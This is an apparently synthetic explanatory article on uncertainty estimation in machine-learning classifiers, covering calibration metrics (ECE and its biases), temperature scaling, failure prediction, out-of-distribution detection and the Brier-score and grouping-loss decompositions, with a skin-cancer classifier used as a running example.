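# Uncertainty estimation in machine learning: calibration, failure prediction, out-of-distribution detection and robustness

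## Which problems does uncertainty estimation cover?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how much a model's predictions can be trusted. It usually relies on a confidence score, which is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction deserves more trust. The score need not be a probability. Some people use these scores to estimate how often predictions of a certain kind will be right. Others use them to catch individual wrong predictions, or to detect inputs that look nothing like the training data. The literature also covers robustness, a model's ability to keep predicting well when its inputs change.

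### Classifiers and confidence scores

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that map an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels. They keep some labelled examples, called held-out data, out of training and use them to choose settings and measure performance, because a large network can fit its training examples much better than new ones.

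For each input, a neural network with K classes computes K real numbers called logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier with three classes, "benign", "atypical mole" and "melanoma", might assign them logits of 2, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04, so the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The classifier predicts "benign", and the probability of that class, 0.74, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score.

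The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, even for a photograph of a chair when "chair" is not one of them. The MSP can never fall below 1/K, and the classifier has no output for "none of these". The formula also doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.74 are right 74% of the time. Training encourages this match, because developers typically minimise a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest for the true probabilities. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in *probly* that the results tend to be less accurate in practice than theory would suggest.

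Confidence scores can also come from other sources. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared several of them on images of skin lesions:

- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained independently (Koole and colleagues used five). Disagreement among the copies signals uncertainty.
- Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same image give different outputs, and their spread serves the same purpose as disagreement in an ensemble.
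- Distance methods look at the network's internal representation of the image, its position in "feature space". An image far from the typical position of every class gets a low score.

Each copy of the model in an ensemble makes its own prediction, so the predictions must be summarised to get a single number. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore separates the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarises them. The measure can be the highest of the copies' averaged probabilities, the entropy of that average (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), or the disagreement between the copies alone.

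Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A common calculation for ensembles takes the entropy of the averaged prediction, treats the mean entropy of the individual members as aleatoric, and treats the rest as epistemic. Suppose an ensemble has two members. For one lesion, both give 50% to benign and 50% to malignant. For another, one member gives 90% to benign and the other gives 90% to malignant. The averaged prediction is 50–50 in both cases, with an entropy of one bit. For the first lesion, each member's entropy is also one bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

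Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this split is a modelling convention, since how an uncertainty is classified depends on the chosen model and the information it receives. For example, two lesions may look identical in a photograph but differ under a microscope. The difference is noise to a model that receives only photographs, however many it trains on, but the model could learn it if it also received biopsy results.

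### Four questions about one classifier

These ideas apply to DERM, a skin-lesion classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM will go live from autumn 2026 in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the NHS can discharge the patient without a dermatologist seeing the case. NICE (2025), the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, supports its use for adults on the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway while the NHS collects more evidence.

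Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for the company that makes DERM, describe how the system works in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*. DERM takes a dermoscopic image, a magnified close-up of the skin, and returns one of seven labels: melanoma, two other skin cancers, two precancerous conditions, atypical mole, or benign. If two labels could fit a lesion, DERM returns the more serious one, so the label may not be the most probable. The company sets thresholds to reach a target, which in live use at the time of the study was to catch more than 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas.

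**Is a stated 80% right 80% of the time?** Suppose DERM's output came with a probability. The probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that four in five lesions labelled "benign, 80%" are benign. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. If 1,000 lesions each have a calibrated 99% probability of being benign, a hospital can expect about ten of them to be something else, but it cannot tell from these probabilities which ten.

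**Which of today's answers are wrong?** A dermatologist who has time to review only ten of sixty cases would like those ten to include the ones the model got wrong. Failure prediction, which many papers call misclassification detection, means using a confidence score to tell wrong predictions from right ones. It requires discrimination, which means that correct predictions should score higher than wrong ones, whatever the scale. A selective classifier declines to answer when the score is below a threshold, so that a person decides instead. The NHS already sends some DERM cases to a person, but based on the patient's group rather than the score of the individual prediction. Guidance in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends a second read for every patient with black or brown skin, because such patients make up few of the cases so far.

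**Does the image show a lesion, and is it of a listed kind?** In the trial by Marsden and colleagues, a separate tool rejected images that were blurry, dark or not dermoscopic. The researchers also excluded lesions wider than 15 mm, under a nail, or on scarred or tattooed skin. These checks do not address the harder case of a sharp image showing a disease that is not on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) assumes that no algorithm can cover every skin disease, so a usable tool must express uncertainty about the ones it was not built for. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one. In most benchmarks, this means deciding whether the input belongs to a new class.

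**Does a new camera lower accuracy?** Marsden and colleagues photographed lesions with an iPhone XR and a clip-on dermoscopic lens. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced that a version of the system had been certified for use on a standard smartphone. The diseases are the same, but the images may differ in sharpness, colour or lighting. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate despite such changes, or when an adversary alters the inputs on purpose.

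The four problems differ in the evidence they require:

| Problem | What researchers measure | Confidence score | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Match between confidence and the frequency of correct predictions | Needed, as a probability | Optional |
| Failure prediction | Ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones | Needed, on any scale | Optional |
| OOD detection | Ranking of in-distribution inputs above others | Needed, on any scale | Needed |
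| Robustness | Accuracy on changed inputs | Not needed | Needed |

Researchers often study one of these problems in isolation. The test set of ISIC 2019, a widely used skin-lesion benchmark, contains an "unknown" category that is absent from the training set and represents out-of-distribution lesions. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed that category before testing, which left 6,191 of the 8,238 images. This is reasonable for a system designed to distinguish eight known categories, but it means the test doesn't measure the system's confidence on the excluded quarter of the images.

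Uncertainty estimates are also used in regression, where a model predicts a quantity, such as the thickness of a tumour, and can give an interval instead of a single value. Similarly, a classifier can return a set of labels, such as "melanoma or atypical mole", chosen to contain the correct one with high probability. Conformal prediction is a general way of building such sets. In active learning, developers ask an expert to label the images on which the model is least certain, hoping to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

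### How inputs can differ from the training data

OOD detection and robustness both depend on what kind of change has occurred. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for a given input unchanged. Its example is a model trained on photographs of dogs that then receives a drawing of a dog, to which the known label still applies. In a medical example from the pooled archive that Koole and colleagues used, one hospital's images have a white background where the other sources have black, but the lesions fall under the same diagnoses.

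Under new-class shift, also called semantic shift, the input's true class is not among those the classifier can predict. In the dog example, a coyote would be such an input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two degrees of this shift, using the example of a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. A meerkat is a new class within the same general context, which many papers call "near" OOD. A photograph of a house number comes from a different context and counts as "far" OOD.

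An unfamiliar variety of a known class falls between a blurred image of a known class and an entirely new class. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is still an ape, so Jaeger and colleagues class it as a covariate shift, which they call subpopulation shift. Tran and colleagues use that name differently, for test data that cover only part of what the training data covered, as when a model trained on dogs in general is tested only on terriers.

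The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has changed meaning. Tran and colleagues observe that earlier work used "OOD detection" for spotting new classes, while recent work applies "out-of-distribution" to any test data that do not follow the training distribution. They instead call the detection of new classes "open set recognition". A claim that a method "works out of distribution" may therefore mean either that it stays accurate on blurred images or that it detects new classes.

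### Where researchers draw the boundary

There is less agreement about which of these problems belong together, and the grouping affects what counts as success.

Jaeger and colleagues group these problems by purpose. They count four separate research fields: misclassification detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, selective classification, and predictive uncertainty quantification, which mostly judges probabilities by proper scoring rules. They argue that all four have the same stated aim of catching a classifier's errors in real use, yet each has its own metrics and baselines. In their own scheme, the overall goal is to avoid silent failures. Robustness helps prevent errors, and confidence scores help detect the errors that remain. They treat calibration as a separate task, useful when a person has to interpret the confidence score but unnecessary for choosing which cases to filter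 out. They also object to the usual test of OOD detection, which checks a score against an "outlier" label that ignores whether the classifier was right. They accept that label when there is no classifier whose errors could be detected, as in pure anomaly detection.

Hofman and colleagues, who built the software library probly, start from the mathematical form in which a model represents its uncertainty. This may be one probability distribution over the classes, a distribution over such distributions, a set of candidate distributions (a "credal set"), or a set of candidate labels. The library then reduces the representation to a number or a decision, and the evaluation depends on the task: calibration, selective prediction, OOD detection, active learning or set-valued prediction. Their list of tasks does not include accuracy under shifted inputs. They describe OOD detection as the usual proxy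 for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that an input from an unseen distribution is the clearest case of ignorance, but Jaeger and colleagues consider the same test a poor substitute for detecting failures.

A third approach groups problems by what people need to run a system safely. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) place calibration and anomaly detection, which includes OOD detection, under "monitoring", the identification of hazards. Calibrated probabilities help a human operator judge when to override a model, and anomaly detectors warn of unusual conditions or new forms of misuse. The paper treats robustness as a separate problem of withstanding hazards, including adversaries and rare extreme events. It allows for some overlap, since a system might also cope with an adversarial input by detecting it or giving it low confidence.

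Tran and colleagues group all these problems under "reliability", which they divide into uncertainty, robust generalisation and adaptation to new data. Uncertainty includes calibration, selective prediction and open set recognition, while robust generalisation includes accuracy under covariate shift. They want a single model to do well on all these tasks without special tuning, and they complain that methods built only for open set recognition often reduce performance on other tasks.

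The choice of grouping can change whether a flag counts as a false alarm. Suppose a clinic buys a new phone whose images have a slight colour cast. DERM still classifies a lesion correctly, but a detector flags the image as unfamiliar. If the aim is to catch failures, as in the scheme of Jaeger and colleagues, the flag is a false alarm, and a dermatologist has spent time checking a correct answer. For monitoring, the same flag may be useful, because the clinic can learn from it that its images no longer resemble those on which the company tested the system.

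## What does calibration mean, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the match between a classifier's predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Definitions differ in whether they require this match for all the probabilities together, for each one separately, or only for the highest.

### Three definitions

Let p(x) be the list of K probabilities that a classifier gives for an input x, and let y be the true class. The strictest definition, joint calibration, covers the whole list. Among all inputs that receive the same list p, each class must occur as often as the list states:

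P(y = k | p(x) = p) = p_k, for every class k and every list p

Suppose a classifier gives many lesions a 50% probability of being benign, 30% of being an atypical mole and 20% of being a melanoma. Joint calibration requires that 50% of these lesions are benign, 30% are atypical moles and 20% are melanomas.

Class-wise calibration considers one class at a time. Of all the lesions with a 20% probability of melanoma, 20% must be melanomas, however the classifier divides the other 80%:

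P(y = k | p_k(x) = q) = q, for every class k and every probability q

Top-label calibration concerns only the predicted class, ŷ(x), and its probability, the MSP. Predictions made with 80% confidence must be right 80% of the time, whichever class they name:

P(y = ŷ(x) | max p_k(x) = c) = c, for every confidence c

A jointly calibrated classifier also meets the other two conditions. Top-label calibration is the least demanding of the three, and it can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesions "benign, 80%" and 100 lesions "melanoma, 80%", and is correct for 90 of the first group and 70 of the second. It is correct for exactly 80% of the lesions overall, but its confidence is ten points too low for benign lesions and ten points too high for melanomas. Top-label calibration also ignores the probabilities given to the other classes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar,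 Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The 10% may matter most to the doctor, but a top-label test doesn't measure whether it is accurate.

Researchers still usually measure top-label calibration, largely because it needs the least data. If a classifier with seven classes rounded its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it could produce 8,008 lists of probabilities, most of which would have no examples in a test set of a few thousand images. Top-label calibration needs only one confidence score per image and a record of whether the prediction was right. The choice of definition can change which method looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite class-wise measurements in which temperature scaling did worse than a related method, vector scaling, despite having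 better top-label calibration.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group similar ones into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, those of an overconfident model fall below it, and those of an underconfident model lie above it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the diagram to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent thousands of predictions or only two.

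Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For n predictions in M bins, where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, the formula is:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf is the average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width. It also reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between acc and conf in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

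Two models might each get seven of ten answers right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.90 to its three wrong ones.

| Model | Bins | Occupied bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten | 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | Ten | 0.8–0.9 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.270 |
| B | Ten | 0.9–1.0 | 7 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.007 |
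| B | Five | 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 0.963 | 0.70 | 0.263 |

Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B has an ECE of 0.277 with ten bins and 0.263 with five, although its answers are the same in both cases. Even the treatment of a bin's edges matters. Guo and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the lower bin, as the table does. Under the opposite convention, it would join the 0.99s, and the ten-bin result would also be 0.263. (ECE takes no account of the fact that Model B gives all its wrong answers a lower score than its right ones.)

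### Why ECE can mislead

Errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall in the same bin. In the five-bin calculation, Model B's slight underconfidence on its right answers offsets some of its overconfidence on the wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error and can be far lower. For any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that cancellation also makes comparisons hard to interpret, because a lower ECE may reflect either better calibration or more cancellation.

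Small samples push the estimate the other way. Suppose Model A's true accuracy is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. In a test of ten answers, it will often get six or eight right by chance, and its ECE will then be 0.10. Averaged over many such tests, its ECE would be about 0.11. With 1,000 answers per test, the average would fall to about 0.012 but never reach zero, because gaps in either direction count as errors and don't cancel out.

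Adding bins therefore reduces one bias but increases the other, because each bin then holds fewer predictions. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the small-sample bias also depends on a model's accuracy, and tends to be smaller for more accurate models. As a result, when they compared recalibrated versions of one network, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions had higher or lower ECE than the others.

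Even with unlimited data, ECE can change sharply when a model's predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A model that gives both a 0.5 probability of label 1 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, its predictions are, if anything, slightly better, but the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499 because each value now belongs to a single input whose outcome is certain. With equal-width bins, the measured error is zero if the number of bins is odd, because both values fall in the middle bin, and about one half if the number is even, because they fall in different bins.

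### Better estimates

Adaptive bins each hold the same number of predictions, so none is nearly empty. With two bins of five answers each, Model B's ECE is 0.273. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in experiments, calibration measures with adaptive bins were less sensitive to the number of bins than measures with equal-width bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out within a bin.

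Debiased estimators subtract the error that chance alone would be expected to produce. Kumar and colleagues analysed one from meteorology, which estimates the squared calibration error:

Σ_m w_m × [(conf_m − acc_m)² − acc_m(1 − acc_m) / (n_m − 1)]

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and w_m is the bin's share of all predictions. The second term is the estimated sampling variance of the bin's accuracy. With B bins, the number of examples needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to √B rather than B. The formula assumes that the model outputs only a limited set of values, so it doesn't detect errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a recalibration method whose final step replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's average. The model's output then has few enough distinct values to measure its calibration error.

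Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed, measures calibration error without bins. It subtracts the confidence of each prediction from 1 if the prediction was right or from 0 if it was wrong. It then averages these differences over nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight, and measures how far the smoothed differences are from zero. Users do not have to choose how widely to smooth, because the method sets the width equal to the resulting error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Smoothing can also replace the bars of a reliability diagram with a curve. In an experiment on statistical testing, this curve mostly agreed with the binned diagram (*Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, 2026).

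These methods are all ways of estimating calibration error, but Błasiok and colleagues asked what they should be estimating. They define the distance to calibration as the smallest average change in a model's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = the minimum of E|f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated models g

In the example with two inputs, moving each probability by 0.001 restores calibration, so the distance is 0.001. If the event to predict is "the answer is right", Model B's distance on its ten answers is 0.263. Lowering every confidence to 0.70 gives a calibrated model at that distance, so Model A is one of the nearest calibrated models to Model B.

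The distance cannot be calculated exactly from confidences and outcomes alone, because it also depends on which inputs received which confidences. Błasiok and colleagues proved that measures using only confidences and outcomes can at best determine the distance up to a roughly quadratic gap, so a result of 0.1 might correspond to a true distance nearer 0.01. They identified three measures that achieve or approach this limit and recommend two for practical use. The first, interval calibration error, is the smallest sum of binned ECE and bin width across possible choices of bins. The second, Laplace kernel calibration error, compares every pair of predictions and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence.

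People who keep using ordinary bins can shift the bin boundaries by a random amount and add the bin width to the measured calibration error. Apart from sampling error, the sum is an upper limit on the distance from perfect calibration. For Model B, this limit is 0.377 with ten bins and 0.463 with five, so the wider bins, which allow more cancellation, give a weaker guarantee.

Ordinary ECE is still the usual measure. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and later work has used 15 such equal-count bins. ECE values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

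### Temperature scaling and its relatives

Developers can often improve calibration without retraining a model. Temperature scaling, the most common way to do so, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier and freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on held-out labelled examples and store the logits.
3. Find the single number T, the temperature, for which softmax(z/T) gives the lowest log loss on those examples. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true class).
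4. Divide the logits of every new input by T before applying the softmax function.

The lesion classifier from the introduction, with logits of 2, 0.5 and 0, gave "benign" a probability of 0.74. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and lowers this probability to 0.54. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the probability to 0.94. An overconfident model therefore needs a temperature above 1, and an underconfident one needs a temperature below 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same.

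Step 3 minimises log loss rather than ECE. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that ECE tends to fall as well, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose Model B chooses between two classes, and its developers fit a temperature to its ten answers. The best temperature is about 2.6, which changes 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.70. Log loss falls from 0.70 to 0.47, but the ten-bin ECE rises from 0.277 to 0.311 because the temperature lowers the confidence of every prediction, including the seven for which high confidence was justified.

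Platt scaling, an older method for two-class models, replaces the logit z with az + b and fits a and b to held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which b = 0. Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by giving each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling also lets each new logit depend on all the original ones.

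Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from the original confidence to the observed frequency, assuming only that higher confidence never means lower accuracy. On Model B's ten answers, it would map 0.90 to 0 and 0.99 to 1. This fits perfectly, but three wrong answers are poor evidence that predictions at 0.90 are never right. Histogram binning is simpler. It fixes the bins in advance and replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin.

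Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted about 10,000 numbers to only 5,000 held-out images. Vector scaling also reached 1.3%, but its multipliers were almost equal, which made it nearly the same as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration came from a single source that one number could correct.

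### From overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues changed how researchers thought about neural networks when they found that the larger networks of 2017 were usually overconfident, with ECE typically between 4% and 10%. In their experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when networks were trained with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) or less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

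They suggested a cause but did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while log loss rose, which means the network's probability estimates got worse even though it chose the right class more often.

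Four years later, the link between accuracy and overconfidence looked much weaker when Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated on ImageNet. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, though more accurate.

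The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The researchers suspected that architecture was a major factor, although the families also differed in how they were trained.

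More recent vision models are often underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs were underconfident on ImageNet. They suggest several possible causes, including larger training sets and stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), but did not test them separately. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two brain-scan classifiers that were also mildly underconfident, a Vision Transformer and a ResNet. Guo and colleagues had found ResNets, an older type of network, to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, with temperatures averaging 0.62, reduced the two classifiers' ECEs from about 0.07 to 0.02. However, all the models for grading diabetic eye disease in *CalibCause* (2026) were overconfident, with ECEs of 0.17 to 0.27.

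### How recalibration can reverse a ranking

Raw ECE includes both a model's general overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling can largely remove, and errors that remain after scaling. In the ImageNet tests by Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, 0.016 against 0.021. Hekler and colleagues present the raw results as contradicting Minderer and colleagues' finding that newer models were better calibrated, but the scaled results fit that finding better.

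Someone who must use a model's probabilities as they are needs the raw expected calibration error (ECE), but a hospital with enough labelled images to fit a temperature should care more about the error that remains after temperature scaling.

Comparisons of calibration are unfair if only some of the models have been recalibrated. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, tested evidential deep learning, which trains a network to estimate how much evidence supports each class. On their main dataset, it had a lower raw ECE than ordinary training, but this advantage disappeared once they fitted a temperature to every model. It had no such advantage on a second dataset. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, report an ECE of 0.010 for their model, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the methods they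 compared it with. Their model includes temperature scaling, which they also list as only one of the ten competing methods, so part of the gap may come from recalibration rather than the rest of the design.

The recalibration method can also matter. *CalibCause* compared teacher models with student models trained to imitate them. After temperature scaling, the students had the lowest ECEs, at about 0.056, while the teachers' were at least 0.117. After vector scaling, all five models had ECEs between 0.025 and 0.036, and a teacher had the lowest. The researchers decided not to rank the models by calibration.

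Recalibration also depends on held-out data that resemble the data the model will be used on. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested brain-tumour classifiers trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% to discourage high confidence. The classifiers were underconfident on the held-out scans, where they were 98–99% accurate, and the fitted temperatures of 0.58 to 0.68 made them more confident. On a harder test set, ECE fell in eight of nine runs, but log loss and the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, stayed the same or got slightly worse. The temperatures had made the classifiers too confident for the harder scans, which would not have been clear from ECE alone.

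## Is calibration sufficient?

Calibration is not enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find its three errors because every prediction has the same confidence of 0.70. Model B is badly calibrated, yet it gives its wrong answers a confidence of 0.90 and its right ones 0.99, so any threshold between those values separates right from wrong perfectly.

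AUROC measures this difference. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random scores, and Model B has an AUROC of 1. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova et al., 2026) notes that neither perfect calibration nor perfect discrimination implies the other.

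### Splitting the Brier score

Proper scoring rules depend on both properties. One such rule is the Brier score. For the event "the answer is right", it is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, so Model A, at 0.21, looks slightly better than Model B, at 0.243.

To see where these numbers come from, group the predictions by confidence. Let w_c be the share of predictions with confidence c, a_c their accuracy, and a the accuracy overall. Within one group, a share a_c of the answers has y = 1 and the rest have y = 0, so the average squared error is:

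a_c(1 − c)² + (1 − a_c)c² = (c − a_c)² + a_c(1 − a_c)

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variance, a(1 − a), minus the variance between the groups. This gives the Murphy decomposition, which takes its name from the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = Σ w_c(c − a_c)² − Σ w_c(a_c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between predictions with different scores. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

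| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.243 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.243 |
| Model B, rescaled to 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Model B, with its two scores swapped | 0.301 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.301 |

All of Model B's loss comes from miscalibration, so replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0 brings its Brier score on these answers to zero. A recalibration method that uses only the score cannot improve Model A's Brier score, because it must replace all ten values of 0.70 with the same number v. The Brier score then becomes (v − 0.70)² + 0.21, which is never below 0.21.

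The last row of the table shows that resolution does not depend on whether right or wrong answers get the higher confidence. If Model B gave 0.90 to its right answers and 0.99 to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.21, but its AUROC would fall to 0. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones well and still give the wrong ones higher confidence. They conclude that accurate probabilities need both good calibration and good separation.

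### Different probabilities behind one score

Model A's remaining loss of 0.21 could have two causes. Each answer may have a 70% chance of being right given everything in the input, in which case no model could rank these answers better. Or seven inputs may be easy for the model and three impossible, even though it gives them all a score of 0.70. The Murphy decomposition can't distinguish these cases because it uses only scores and outcomes.

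A finer split does. Let s be the score, q the true probability that the answer is right given the input, and r the average of q over all inputs that receive the same score. For the Brier score, the expected loss is:

E(s − r)² + E(r − q)² + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is the calibration loss, which equals Murphy's reliability. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score. The third is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the outcome. Kull and Flach showed in 2015 that the same split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities), with a measure of distance that depends on the rule. The calibration and grouping losses add up to the excess loss, which a perfect model would avoid.

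*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns a group of people a risk of 60%. Some of them might have a true risk of 100% and the others 20%. If the two subgroups are equally large, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.08. Even a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can give the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, so a score of 70% could cover cases with true probabilities of 55% and 85% without changing any predicted class.

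*Beyond calibration* also lists published works, including a textbook, that define or describe calibrated scores as the true probabilities. This is a mistake, because calibrated scores only have to match the true probabilities on average.

### Measuring grouping loss

Nobody knows the true probability for an individual photograph, so grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound:

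1. Run the network on labelled test images. Record each confidence, whether the answer was right, and the network's internal representation of the image.
2. Sort the images into 15 bins by confidence and split them into two halves.
3. On one half, fit a decision tree in each bin that divides the images into regions of the representation space with different accuracy.
4. On the other half, measure the accuracy in each region and how far it varies around the accuracy of the whole bin.
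5. Subtract the variation expected from chance and the variation that arises because each bin mixes slightly different confidences.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time in a bin around 0.7, but 60% of the time on one half of the bin's examples and 80% on the other. The estimated grouping loss for that bin, before the corrections, is 0.01. The true loss may be higher, since accuracy can also vary within each half.

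The researchers tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found no substantial grouping loss in any network on ImageNet's validation images. The results differed on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. There, ConvNeXt Tiny, a small convolutional network, had a calibration loss of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036. Isotonic regression removed the calibration loss, but the estimated grouping loss was then 0.039. A Vision Transformer of similar accuracy had a higher calibration loss, 0.044, but an estimated grouping loss of only 0.019. The two networks would therefore rank in opposite orders by calibration loss and by grouping loss.

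Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss because it changes only the score. Two images that receive the same score before recalibration also do so afterwards. If recalibration merges several scores into one, the grouping loss can rise.

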